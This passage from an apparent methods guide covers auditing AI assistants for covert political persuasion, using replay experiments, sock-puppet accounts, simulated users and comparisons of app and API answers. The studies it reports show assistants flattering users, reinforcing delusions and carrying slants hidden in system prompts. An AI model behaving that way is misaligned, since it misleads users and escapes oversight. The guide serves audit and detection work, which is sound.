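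OpenAI already replays conversations on a large scale, but to predict misbehavior rather than measure persuasion. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and generated a new one with a model awaiting release. Their largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live product, such as web searches that may return different results later. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

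Velez and colleagues also found that replay results can be misleading. They tested drafts of their hidden instruction on real opening messages. With the final version, the assistant brought up UBI in 30% of conversations when the instruction favored the policy and 23% when it opposed it. The gap was wider in the first week of live use, when 29% of people with the favorable assistant encountered UBI, compared with 16% of people with the opposing one.

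The same chatbot model words its reply differently each time, so researchers have to compare the positions the replies take. They also have to replay messages under the same variant to learn how often the position changes by chance. If a retrained model answers everything differently, there may be no unaffected users to leave out.

Replay is also reliable only up to the first reply that differs between the groups. Until then, a user would have had the same experience in either group, so their assignment doesn't affect whether they reach that point. Afterward, the slanted reply may lead them to ask different questions. Researchers should therefore classify users by whether they ever reached a differing reply, not by how many they reached.

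### Selecting on what users did after assignment

Simply comparing everyone in each group who discussed UBI would be badly misleading, because the persuading assistant changes who discusses it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 100 of them would bring up UBI themselves, of whom 80 support it. In the control group, only those 100 discuss it. In the other group, the assistant also raises it with 500 more people, half of whom support it, so 330 of the 600 people who discuss it are supporters. Even if nobody changed their mind, support among those who discussed UBI would be 80% in the control group and 55% in the other.

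Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that selecting people by a variable the treatment may have changed, or adjusting for that variable, can bias the result by any amount in either direction. More users would not fix this bias. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found the mistake in 46.7% of them. In 12%, the article's own results showed that the treatment had changed the variable.

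Answer audits can have this problem too. Coppock (2019) discusses a study that emailed election officials under different names. Latino names got replies 64.8% of the time and non-Latino white names 70.5%, so comparing the friendliness of the replies meant comparing different sets of officials.

The rule for selecting users must therefore be the same in both groups and must not depend on anything the variant changed. Researchers can partly check this by counting. If they assigned users evenly and the rule picks 5,200 from one group and 4,800 from the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 16,000 tests. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) describes an automated check of this kind, which can catch problems such as a new link that sends more users from one group to the page where a second experiment starts. The selected users can still differ between groups when the counts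 are equal, so researchers should also compare their earlier answers and check that the variant had no effect on the users left out.

### False alarms that multiply

If an update affects none of 20 unrelated issues and researchers test each one at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest of *m* p-values by *m*, the next by *m* − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. This is why four of the nine ratings in the eight-week test had the same adjusted p-value of 0.049. The smallest p-value, about 0.0054, was multiplied by nine to give 0.049, and the next three adjusted values could not be lower than that.

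These corrections make small effects hard to find when a company checks hundreds of issues. The company could instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Velez and colleagues did this for 17 subgroups. The company could then retest the flagged issues on new users.

Checking the data repeatedly also raises the false-alarm rate. If researchers test five times at even intervals and stop at the first significant result, the rate rises from 5% to 14%. With 50 checks it is about 32%, which matters for a holdout group that someone can look at every week. To avoid this, researchers can set one analysis date in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check. For five checks, requiring 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96 keeps the overall rate at 5%.

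One-sided tests need fewer people, but only if researchers choose the direction beforehand. If they choose it after seeing the estimate, the false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%. An ordinary update almost always needs a two-sided test, because nobody knows which way it might lean and users may react against a slant. In the eight-week test, the one-sided p-value of 0.025 is consistent with the 95% interval, which began at zero, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond each end. The interval that matches a one-sided test at 5% is the 90% interval, which ran from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD.

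### Reporting a null result

"No significant effect" is almost useless by itself, because a small enough test will rarely find anything. It is more helpful to report the far end of the confidence interval, since the data exclude effects larger than that. For example, each null result in the weekly surveys of the eight-week test excluded effects above roughly 0.06 SD.

Researchers can also run an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest effect that would matter before seeing any data, then test whether the true effect is smaller. The effect passes if its 90% interval lies entirely between minus and plus that threshold. If researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data, they could always pick one just large enough for the effect to pass. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero requires about 10% more people than an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as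 the threshold.

Suppose a company tests an update on 40,000 users and keeps another 40,000 on the old model. It asks all of them about a ballot measure on which opinion is evenly divided, and decides beforehand that a shift of one percentage point would matter. Users' earlier answers predict half of the variation, so adjusting for them gives a standard error of 50 × √(2/40,000 × 0.5), or 0.25 points. Support is 0.45 points higher with the new model, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.94. The difference is not significant, but it is 2.2 standard errors below the threshold (p = 0.014), so the company can rule out a one-point shift. Without the earlier answers, the interval around the same estimate would have been −0.24 to 1.14, too wide to rule out a shift of that size.

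Now suppose replay shows that the two models took different positions with only a tenth of users, and that support among those users is 4.5 points higher with the new model. The standard error for this group is 0.79 points, so the effect is clearly above zero. The average effect across all users is still 0.45 points, a tenth of 4.5, but the interval now runs from 0.30 to 0.60. The update did move opinion, by less than the company's threshold on average but by several points among the people who discussed the measure with the new model.

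## Building scripted users who question the assistant

Outsiders who can't run a belief experiment on an assistant can still run a sock-puppet audit. They create accounts, give each one a persona, build up a conversation history, ask the test question, follow up according to a fixed rule, log everything and repeat the procedure many times. An accidental difference between accounts at any step can be mistaken for a difference in how the assistant treats its users.

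### From a new account to a logged answer

Each persona should have a new account. If one account poses first as a conservative and then as a liberal, an assistant with memory can bring up details from the conservative's conversations, and deleting those conversations may not prevent this. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) had fictional users disclose personal details to five commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chats and saved memories and waited 48 hours, but all five chatbots still revealed some of the details.

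A persona can have a full biography or just a single opinion. Jarin and colleagues gave each persona about 83 attributes and made the details unusual enough that a chatbot could not have guessed them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) varied only the user's view of the topic. On abortion, for example, it used five personas, from strongly conservative through undecided to strongly liberal.

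Timoneda's personas revealed their views in seven scripted messages: a greeting, a sentence on why the topic was on their mind, three messages that gave their opinion and reacted to the replies, a summary and a thank-you. They then asked the test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the assistant had said. Other users asked the question with no introduction, to show how each model answers without knowing the user's views. The study covered six models and five topics, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and persona. All 7,500 conversations ran through developer interfaces or on local copies of the models.

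The follow-ups asked for a direct answer but not for a particular one, so they did not push the assistant toward either side. Every persona also pressed in the same way. If the personas had pressed only after evasive answers, and the assistant had been more evasive with conservatives, the conservative personas would have pressed more often. The later answers they received would then not have been comparable with those given to other personas.

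A history that spans several conversations is more realistic but harder to keep equal across accounts. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT's memory feature to record typical Republican views for one new account and typical Democratic views for another. Repeating short statements up to ten times had no effect, so they discussed each topic with ChatGPT instead. It stored the Democratic account's support for abortion rights after eight messages and its support for diversity programs after one. With the Republican account, ChatGPT kept offering counterarguments. After 20 messages against diversity programs, it had still not stored the view, and the researchers had to tell it to remember. By then the accounts differed in more than their politics, because one had a long argument in its history. Entering the views as custom instructions,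 in a settings box where users describe themselves, avoids this problem, and the researchers tried that too.

Researchers need to check that the assistant has registered the persona. If it hasn't, two personas may get the same answers only because the assistant can't tell them apart. After ordinary chats, Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT had stored 81% of the personas' details, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. The memory page users can open showed about 20% less than the chatbots had stored, so the researchers also asked the chatbots what they remembered. Timoneda had each model place the user on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal) after the test question. That order was sensible, because asking earlier could have drawn attention to the user's politics.

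The log should include every message and reply in full, the time, the model version and settings, and any refusals or failed runs.

Companies may also lock or suspend accounts that look automated. Jarin and colleagues left out Grok because its bot detection made automated conversations unreliable. Researchers should report lost accounts and conversations for each persona, since uneven losses can distort an audit just as uneven dropout distorts a belief experiment.

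### Matched pairs and twins

Two personas form a matched pair if they differ in only one attribute, like the résumés from Emily and Lakisha. But an assistant can give different answers even to identical users, so a difference within a matched pair may be due to chance. Researchers measure this random variation with twin accounts, which have the same persona and ask the same questions at the same time.

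Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, audited Google and Bing in 2012 and 2013. To test an attribute with *x* possible values, they created *x* + 1 accounts, two of which were identical. For gender, they created one male account, one "other" and two female. The difference between the two female accounts' search results measured the noise from updates to the search index, inconsistencies between data centers and the companies' own A/B tests. The researchers counted a difference between genders as personalization only if it was larger than this noise.

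Earlier searches could also affect later ones. People who searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got links to its stores in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers left 11 minutes between searches. Chatbot auditors can start a new conversation for each test question and use a separate browser profile for each account, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes.

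Hannák and colleagues also had 300 real people run a set of searches, and sent each search from two new accounts at the same moment. After subtracting the differences between the new accounts, they found that personalization had changed 11.7% of the real users' results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. Invented users got much less personalization. Of the traits the researchers varied, including age, income and search history, only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. Location also explained most of the personalization real users saw on Google, but the invented histories may have been too thin to have an effect. Sock puppets with a few days of history are similarly weak evidence about people who have used an assistant every day for two years.

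Twins matter even more for chatbots, which word almost every reply differently. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu calculated what share of the distinct words in two accounts' answers appeared in both. The average was 24% for the Republican and Democratic accounts and 31% for the Democratic account and a blank one. Without a twin, nobody can tell whether 24% is low, because two identical accounts might share no more words than that.

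The Republican account also got one answer in short paragraphs while the others got headings and bullet points. The researchers suspected that a new style had reached the accounts at different times. Asking one account the same question 50 times would not expose a difference like this, because all 50 answers could come from the same version. Each persona therefore needs several accounts as well as repeated conversations.

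### Three personas and a rent cap

Suppose researchers want to know how an assistant treats people who ask about a ballot measure to cap rent increases. They invent a 35-year-old nurse who rents an apartment in Sacramento and make three versions of her. In earlier conversations of equal length, one says that rents need a cap, one says that caps discourage building, and one discusses housing without taking a side. All three then ask whether the cap is a good idea. The researchers score the answers from 0 (only the case against) to 10 (only the case for). The average scores are 6.2 for the supporter, 4.4 for the opponent and 6.0 for the undecided nurse.

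| Comparison | Difference | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of identical accounts | 0.3 | Chance alone produces differences of about this size |
| Supporter minus opponent | 1.8 | The answer depends on the user's stated view |
| Supporter minus undecided | 0.2 | The assistant does not detectably adjust to supporters |
| Opponent minus undecided | −1.6 | The assistant adjusts its answer toward opponents |

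The undecided nurse serves as a baseline, because comparing only the supporter and the opponent would not show which of them the assistant had adjusted to. The nurse has to discuss housing for as long as the others do, because comparing them with a brand-new account would mix the effect of an opinion with the effect of having any history.

None of these comparisons can detect a slant that everyone receives. If the company told the assistant to favor the cap, all three averages might rise by two points and the differences would stay the same. The undecided nurse's 6.0 could result from such an instruction or from a fair reading of the evidence. To detect this covert persuasion, researchers need another comparison, such as the same script run before an update or on a rival assistant.

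Changing only one attribute is also hard. If the opponent cites economists and the supporter describes an eviction, the assistant may be responding to the kind of argument rather than the side. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) separates a user's politics from the position the user defends. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. For each political orientation, the researchers had a model write three arguments for every proposition and three against it, then checked them by hand. This let them compare users with different politics who took the same side.

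### Fixed scripts and users played by a model

Some fixed scripts are only a sentence or two long. Zilinsky (2026), in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, told 12 models "I am socially and economically liberal", or the conservative equivalent, and asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. Each model answered ten times for each combination of voter and party order, giving 480 answers. Anyone can send the same words again after an update, so a change in the answers beyond the usual random variation must come from the assistant.

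Longer scripts become awkward because the scripted user can't respond to what the assistant says. If the assistant asks which state the user lives in, the next message in the script won't answer the question. Even with a fixed script, the conversation can differ between runs, because the assistant's replies vary and can influence what it says next. Timoneda found that all six models took a side on abortion at some point before the test question, so their final answers may partly follow from those earlier replies.

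Researchers can instead have a second language model play the user. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), GPT chatted with companion apps such as Replika and then said goodbye. People then checked the apps' replies for manipulative tactics. A fixed script could hardly have kept up a natural conversation with each app.

Models are not very good at imitating people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers are wordier, more uniformly polite and more forthcoming with details than real ones. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), they also cooperate until they reach their goal, whereas real users often get confused or lose trust and leave. In a persuasion audit, a simulated user might sit through arguments that would make a real person leave. *Pretrained Persona Mixture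 Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) adds that simulated users can be sycophantic and drift away from their personas. A simulated user that gradually came to agree with the assistant would ask different questions later in the conversation.

The simulated user can also be politically biased. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had models imitate 1,186 real users of X. Giving the models samples of a person's past posts made the imitations more consistent but also more extreme, and the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% when it was given their past posts. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found a center-left bias in how models voted when playing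 members of the parliament and in how well they kept to a member's position.

In the rent-cap audit, the undecided nurse might start arguing for one side, or the opponent might become so strident that the assistant responded to the tone. The researchers would then blame the assistant for a difference that their own simulated users caused.

Researchers can reduce this risk by supervising the simulated user. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs the model playing the user not to hint at the behavior the researchers are looking for. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses a separate check to mark conversations invalid if the simulated user contradicts its persona or invents facts. For comparing personas, the safest method is probably to have a model write the messages once, have people check them, and send the same messages every time. This is less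 realistic, but the researchers know exactly what each persona said.

### Model-driven accounts on X

Morosini and colleagues reduced the effect of the simulated user's slant. They built 14 personas from US census data and the Pew Research Center's political typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups, such as Populist Right and Progressive Left. GPT-4o played all of them on X in November 2024. For each post in the feed, the model chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or do nothing.

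The plan was to run 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in total, and divide them randomly and evenly among four conditions. The baseline accounts gave X the persona's own location, age and gender. Each of the other three conditions changed either the location, the birth date or the gender suggested by the name. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so a 25-year-old persona whose account had a 55-year-old's birth date would still react to posts as a 25-year-old.

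The quantity they wanted to estimate, called the estimand, was

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

E is the expected value, and *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. X receives one of two profiles, *s*₁ or *s*₀, and π is the user's rule for reacting to posts. Because π is the same for both profiles, any difference must begin with X's response to the profile, though it may grow as the feed and the user's reactions influence each other. Comparing real 25-year-olds with real 55-year-olds would change both *s* and π. If GPT-4o plays the persona badly, it does so under both profiles, and an error that adds the same amount to both averages cancels out.

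Many accounts failed verification at sign-up, so only 826 ran. They lasted a median of 12 days and logged 243,259 exposures to posts. Account lifespan did not differ detectably between conditions.

Each account divided its time between X's algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Amplification is the percentage by which a kind of post's share of the For You feed exceeds its share of the Following feed. For example, political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed, so an amplification of 14.2% means they made up about 43% of the For You feed.

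| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

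Four of these figures (−6.1%, +3.4%, −1.4% and −4.0%) are not clearly different from zero. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, so it was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with.

The contrast in toxic posts is large, but GPT-4o's slant does not cancel out in this comparison, because left-leaning and right-leaning personas had different instructions. GPT-4o also behaved oddly, opening the replies to 57% of posts and following only 13 authors in the whole experiment. If it opened toxic threads more often when playing a progressive, X may have shown that persona more of them as a result. The comparison included only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas.

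Changing the profile had little effect on average. The researchers tested the effects of three attributes on six outcomes, and two of the 18 effects were significant. An older age in the profile increased the extra toxic content in X's For You feed by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarizing content by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

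These averages may hide effects that differ by persona. When Morosini and colleagues analyzed each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For all six outcomes, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the profile had no effect on any persona. The same change could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they had planned only 20 accounts per persona in each condition and ended up with fewer. X probably responded to the profiles, but the experiment isn't a reliable guide to how it would treat a particular kind of user.

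### From feeds to conversations

The same estimand works for chatbots. An assistant may have access to a user's name, location, custom instructions and saved memories, and researchers can change one of these while every account asks the same questions. A script can send identical words from each account, so researchers don't need a model to keep behavior constant. The custom-instruction test by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu was a small version of this design.

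It is harder to vary a user's identity while holding their behavior fixed when the user reveals that identity by talking. On X, researchers can change the age in a user's profile without changing what the user clicks on. In a conversation, the user's words are both the behavior and the main evidence of who is asking, so researchers can't change one and hold the other fixed. The best they can do is vary the earlier messages and keep the test question the same, as Timoneda did.

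A model's flaws in imitating a user would also matter more in a conversation. On X, GPT-4o only chose among four actions, so its writing style could not affect how the platform responded, but in a chat the assistant would respond to everything the model wrote.

Chatbots also lack a built-in baseline like X's chronological feed. Auditors of a chatbot pick the questions themselves, whereas X's algorithm picked the posts. Ten thousand answers about rent caps would show how an assistant handles that question, but not whether it brings up rent caps when people ask about something else. To test that, sock puppets would have to chat about topics like job hunting and household budgets and record whether the assistant mentions rent caps unprompted.

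If a topic came up in 3.4% of conversations, as UBI did in the eight-week experiment, an auditor who held 20 everyday conversations would have only an even chance of seeing it mentioned. Holding many more can be slow. Jarin and colleagues needed two months to collect about 3,800 conversations, partly because of the chatbots' usage limits.

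## Testing the app people use rather than the developer interface

Most researchers avoid the apps' usage limits by sending their questions through the API. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. An API can return thousands of answers overnight, but they come from a model without most of what the company adds in its app. If one of those additions causes the slant, as happened when Grok kept bringing up South Africa, an API audit may miss it.

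### What lies between the model and the user

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford, divides the path from question to answer into nine layers. These are the ones most likely to matter for political answers:

| Layer | In the app | Through the API | How it could slant an answer about a rent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The company's system prompt | None, unless the developer writes some | Telling the model which side to favor |
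| Routing | The company picks the model version, sometimes according to the message | The developer names the model | Sending political questions to a different model |
| Search | The app may search the web unprompted | Off, unless the developer turns it on | Preferring landlords' or tenants' websites |
| Memory and user settings | Saved details, past chats, custom instructions | Only what the developer sends | Fitting the answer to the user's politics |
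| Reasoning settings | The company's choice | Partly the developer's choice | Weighing fewer arguments before answering |
| Filters | The company may block or alter a reply | The raw reply, though some filtering may remain | Removing one side's argument |

Companies also rely on these layers for safety. Anthropic, for example, adds extra monitoring and a system prompt to its deployed models to reduce election-related abuse.

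Testing the app covers all its layers at once but does not show which one caused a slant. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that auditors mostly examine either the model alone or the whole application, and so overlook the components in between.

### The same questions by both routes

Wang and colleagues measured how much the layers change answers. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the app and the closest matching API model. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering subjects such as science, arithmetic, social bias and sycophancy. Their software waited until every session had the right model selected and the text ready, then sent the question by both routes within seconds. They asked each question five times.

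The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the app answers, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. They were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, switching from the API to the app changed accuracy about as much as switching between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 within the API.

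Some gaps were much larger. The sycophancy benchmark uses disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and adds a second version of each dispute told by the other party. A model that clears both narrators sides with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cleared both in 27% of disputes through the API and 56% in the app. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app, so an auditor using only the API would have ranked them in the wrong order for app users.

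Klem and Peters ran the same kind of sycophancy test on four chatbots and collected 57,000 responses. The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, but DeepSeek sided with both narrators in 82.3% of disputes through the API and only 43% in the app. Auditors therefore can't correct API results by adding a fixed amount.

They can't reliably recreate the app by copying its settings, either. Wang and colleagues gave the API models versions of the apps' system prompts that had circulated publicly. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The prompts did change the answers, though often by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction:

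| Share of disputes in which the model sided with both narrators | API | API with copied prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |

The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing how randomly the models chose their words did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing how long they reasoned significantly affected it in only one of eight tests.

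The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same model, so part of the gap may come from different weights. They also used paid accounts, turned memory off, and either turned search off or told the model not to use it. Memory and search probably matter a great deal for political answers, so the gap there could be larger. But most of the questions had a correct answer, and a two-point drop in arithmetic is weak evidence of how an assistant discusses rent caps.

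Newer models can still respond differently through the API than in the apps. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-6-Luna, and found lower hostility scores through the API.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

A single question may not reveal how an assistant behaves in a longer conversation. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half in the app and half through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. For the app conversations, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two people graded every reply for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or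 suggesting professional help. They counted each instance and weighted it by strength.

| Average score per reply | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Sycophancy (part of harmful behavior) | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed 85% less harmful behavior than ChatGPT-4o through the API, but only 69% less in the app. The differences between app and API for ChatGPT-5 are small enough to be due to chance, since each column covers only 14 conversations.

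OpenAI's documentation presented these API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, so they should have been the best available substitute for the app. However, Kirgis and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter for *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* because scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those obtained directly from the companies. OpenRouter could therefore account for some of the difference that Kirgis and colleagues measured.

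API results can also change within two months under the same model name, which is just as worrying for auditors. In mid-August 2025, the creator of the benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues adapted tested ChatGPT-5 through the API and recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same opening messages and API model name, and helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. A difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change, because the results for ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the two dates. The model name ended in "latest" and pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time, so OpenAI could replace the model without changing the name.

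Both models are now old, and the study measured sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, not political persuasion. It shows that testing the app instead of the developer interface, or testing on a different date, can reverse an audit's conclusion, but not how often this happens with political questions.

### An unannounced change to Grok

Scarso and colleagues tested a more political statement. It began with accepted evolutionary biology and ended by describing migration as a genetic threat to ethnic groups, a conclusion mainstream biologists reject. They asked models to rate the statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100, and repeated the test four times between October 2025 and February 2026 through both the APIs and the web apps.

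In the first round, Grok 4's ratings in the web app ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. In the second, about a week later, they were all between 70 and 75. The API average was 24.8 both times, so anyone testing only the API would have seen no change. Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on November 7, but xAI published no documentation.

Another possible explanation is that the web app started routing requests to a model like the faster version of Grok that scored 70 through the API later that month. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart.

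By February the pattern had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast still rated the claim at about 75 through the API, but in the web app it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. It gave no reasoning with the zeros, and Scarso and colleagues interpret them as a malfunction rather than a change of view. Other models differed in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim at 15 through the API and 36 in the app, while Claude Opus 4.1 had earlier refused to rate it in all 15 app runs but rated it at 25 every time through the API.

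### When two accounts get different assistants

Companies run A/B tests on their apps all the time, and outside auditors can't see which accounts are in which group. Suppose a company is testing a new version on 10% of accounts, and its answers score two points higher on the ten-point scale for favoring a rent cap. If an auditor uses one account to pose as a supporter of the cap and another to pose as an opponent, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them gets the new version. That would create a false two-point gap between the accounts, or make a real gap grow, shrink or disappear.

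Using several accounts for each persona reduces this error; with ten, the typical false gap falls to about 0.27 points. If the company instead assigns a version at random to each conversation, repeated runs average out the difference even with one account per persona.

Wang and colleagues ran the stereotype benchmark from three accounts at each company to see whether results differed between accounts. The Claude and Gemini accounts gave very similar results. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a spread almost as large as the average gap between API and app. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the test treated all the answers as independent even though every account answered the same 200 questions. Comparing the accounts question by question would probably have been more sensitive, so this check does not rule out hidden variants.

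If an auditor tests the conservative persona on Monday and the liberal one on Friday, the effects of an update on Wednesday will look like political bias. Sending both personas' questions within seconds of each other avoids this, unless the company is releasing an update to some accounts before others. Auditors can then repeat the whole set on other days to see whether the result lasts.

It also helps to send the same questions to a fixed API model each time. Some API model names include a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", and should keep referring to one version. If answers from the dated model stay the same while those from the app change, the auditor can be fairly confident that the questions and the scoring did not cause the change.

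Nobody outside the company can rerun last month's app, so dated logs are the only evidence of how it answered. Wang and colleagues saved the complete web page for every answer, and Scarso and colleagues kept screenshots. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a public website that records the date, model, response and exact version of the Wikipedia page used in each test. The site switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Because the log names the model, readers can see that a change in responses that month might come from the switch.

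Auditors should not try to remove every difference in routing. OpenAI can move sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a model that reasons for longer, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that this happens through the API. If a router sends angry users' political questions to a different model, those users get different answers, and an audit should count the difference as part of how the assistant treats them.

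### When to use the API

The API's biggest advantage is scale. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 app queries every three hours, and they cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make the work manageable. At that rate, sending the about 75,000 user messages in Timoneda's audit of political answers would take two months of nonstop querying. App tests also break when a company redesigns a page or blocks automated accounts.

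The API also gives researchers more control. They can change one instruction while holding the rest fixed, or add a secret instruction like the one in the eight-week experiment and check whether their scoring detects it. If the scoring misses a slant the researchers planted themselves, it is unlikely to detect one planted by a company. Dated model versions also let other researchers repeat the test until the company retires them.

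The API is often the better choice for questions about the model itself, such as whether retraining made it favor one party. It is poorly suited to finding covert persuasion by a company, because the easiest place to put a slant is in the app's system prompt. Auditors could use the API to test hundreds of issues and then test a smaller set in the app. That set should include issues on which the API answers looked balanced, since those answers would not show a slant added by the app.

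Testing only the API also makes results easy for a company to dispute. In October 2026, a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of questions about voting. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an API. The nonprofit said it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, but readers can't check this internal comparison. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions in its app to improve answers to people seeking voting advice. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, NPR, 2026) covers the dispute, and *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes both sides.

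App audits can be useful without being huge. *AI and Elections*, from the States United Democracy Center, tested the free version of ChatGPT and Google's search AI, which researchers used both in a private browser window and through an account with a history of visiting election-skeptic websites. The news site CyberScoop reported that they collected nearly 1,000 responses from users in six swing states over two rounds, in 2025 and 2026. That is enough to find common errors in the products voters use, but probably not to detect a subtle slant on one issue.

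## How answers change with who seems to be asking

An audit that uses one kind of account shows how an assistant answers one kind of person. Other people may get different answers because models tend to move toward the views of whoever is asking, a form of sycophancy called accommodation. Training probably encourages this, since the people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of 16 million responses to election questions, in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed the answers to varying degrees.

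Covert persuasion is harder to find when an assistant adapts its answers to users' apparent views. If it tells liberals one thing and conservatives another, an auditor who poses only as a liberal may conclude that it leans left, and an auditor who averages its answers to both groups may conclude that it is balanced.

### Announcing a party

For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used an API to collect 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main comparison used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' survey answers. They measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the response scale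 to turn one group's pattern of answers into another's.

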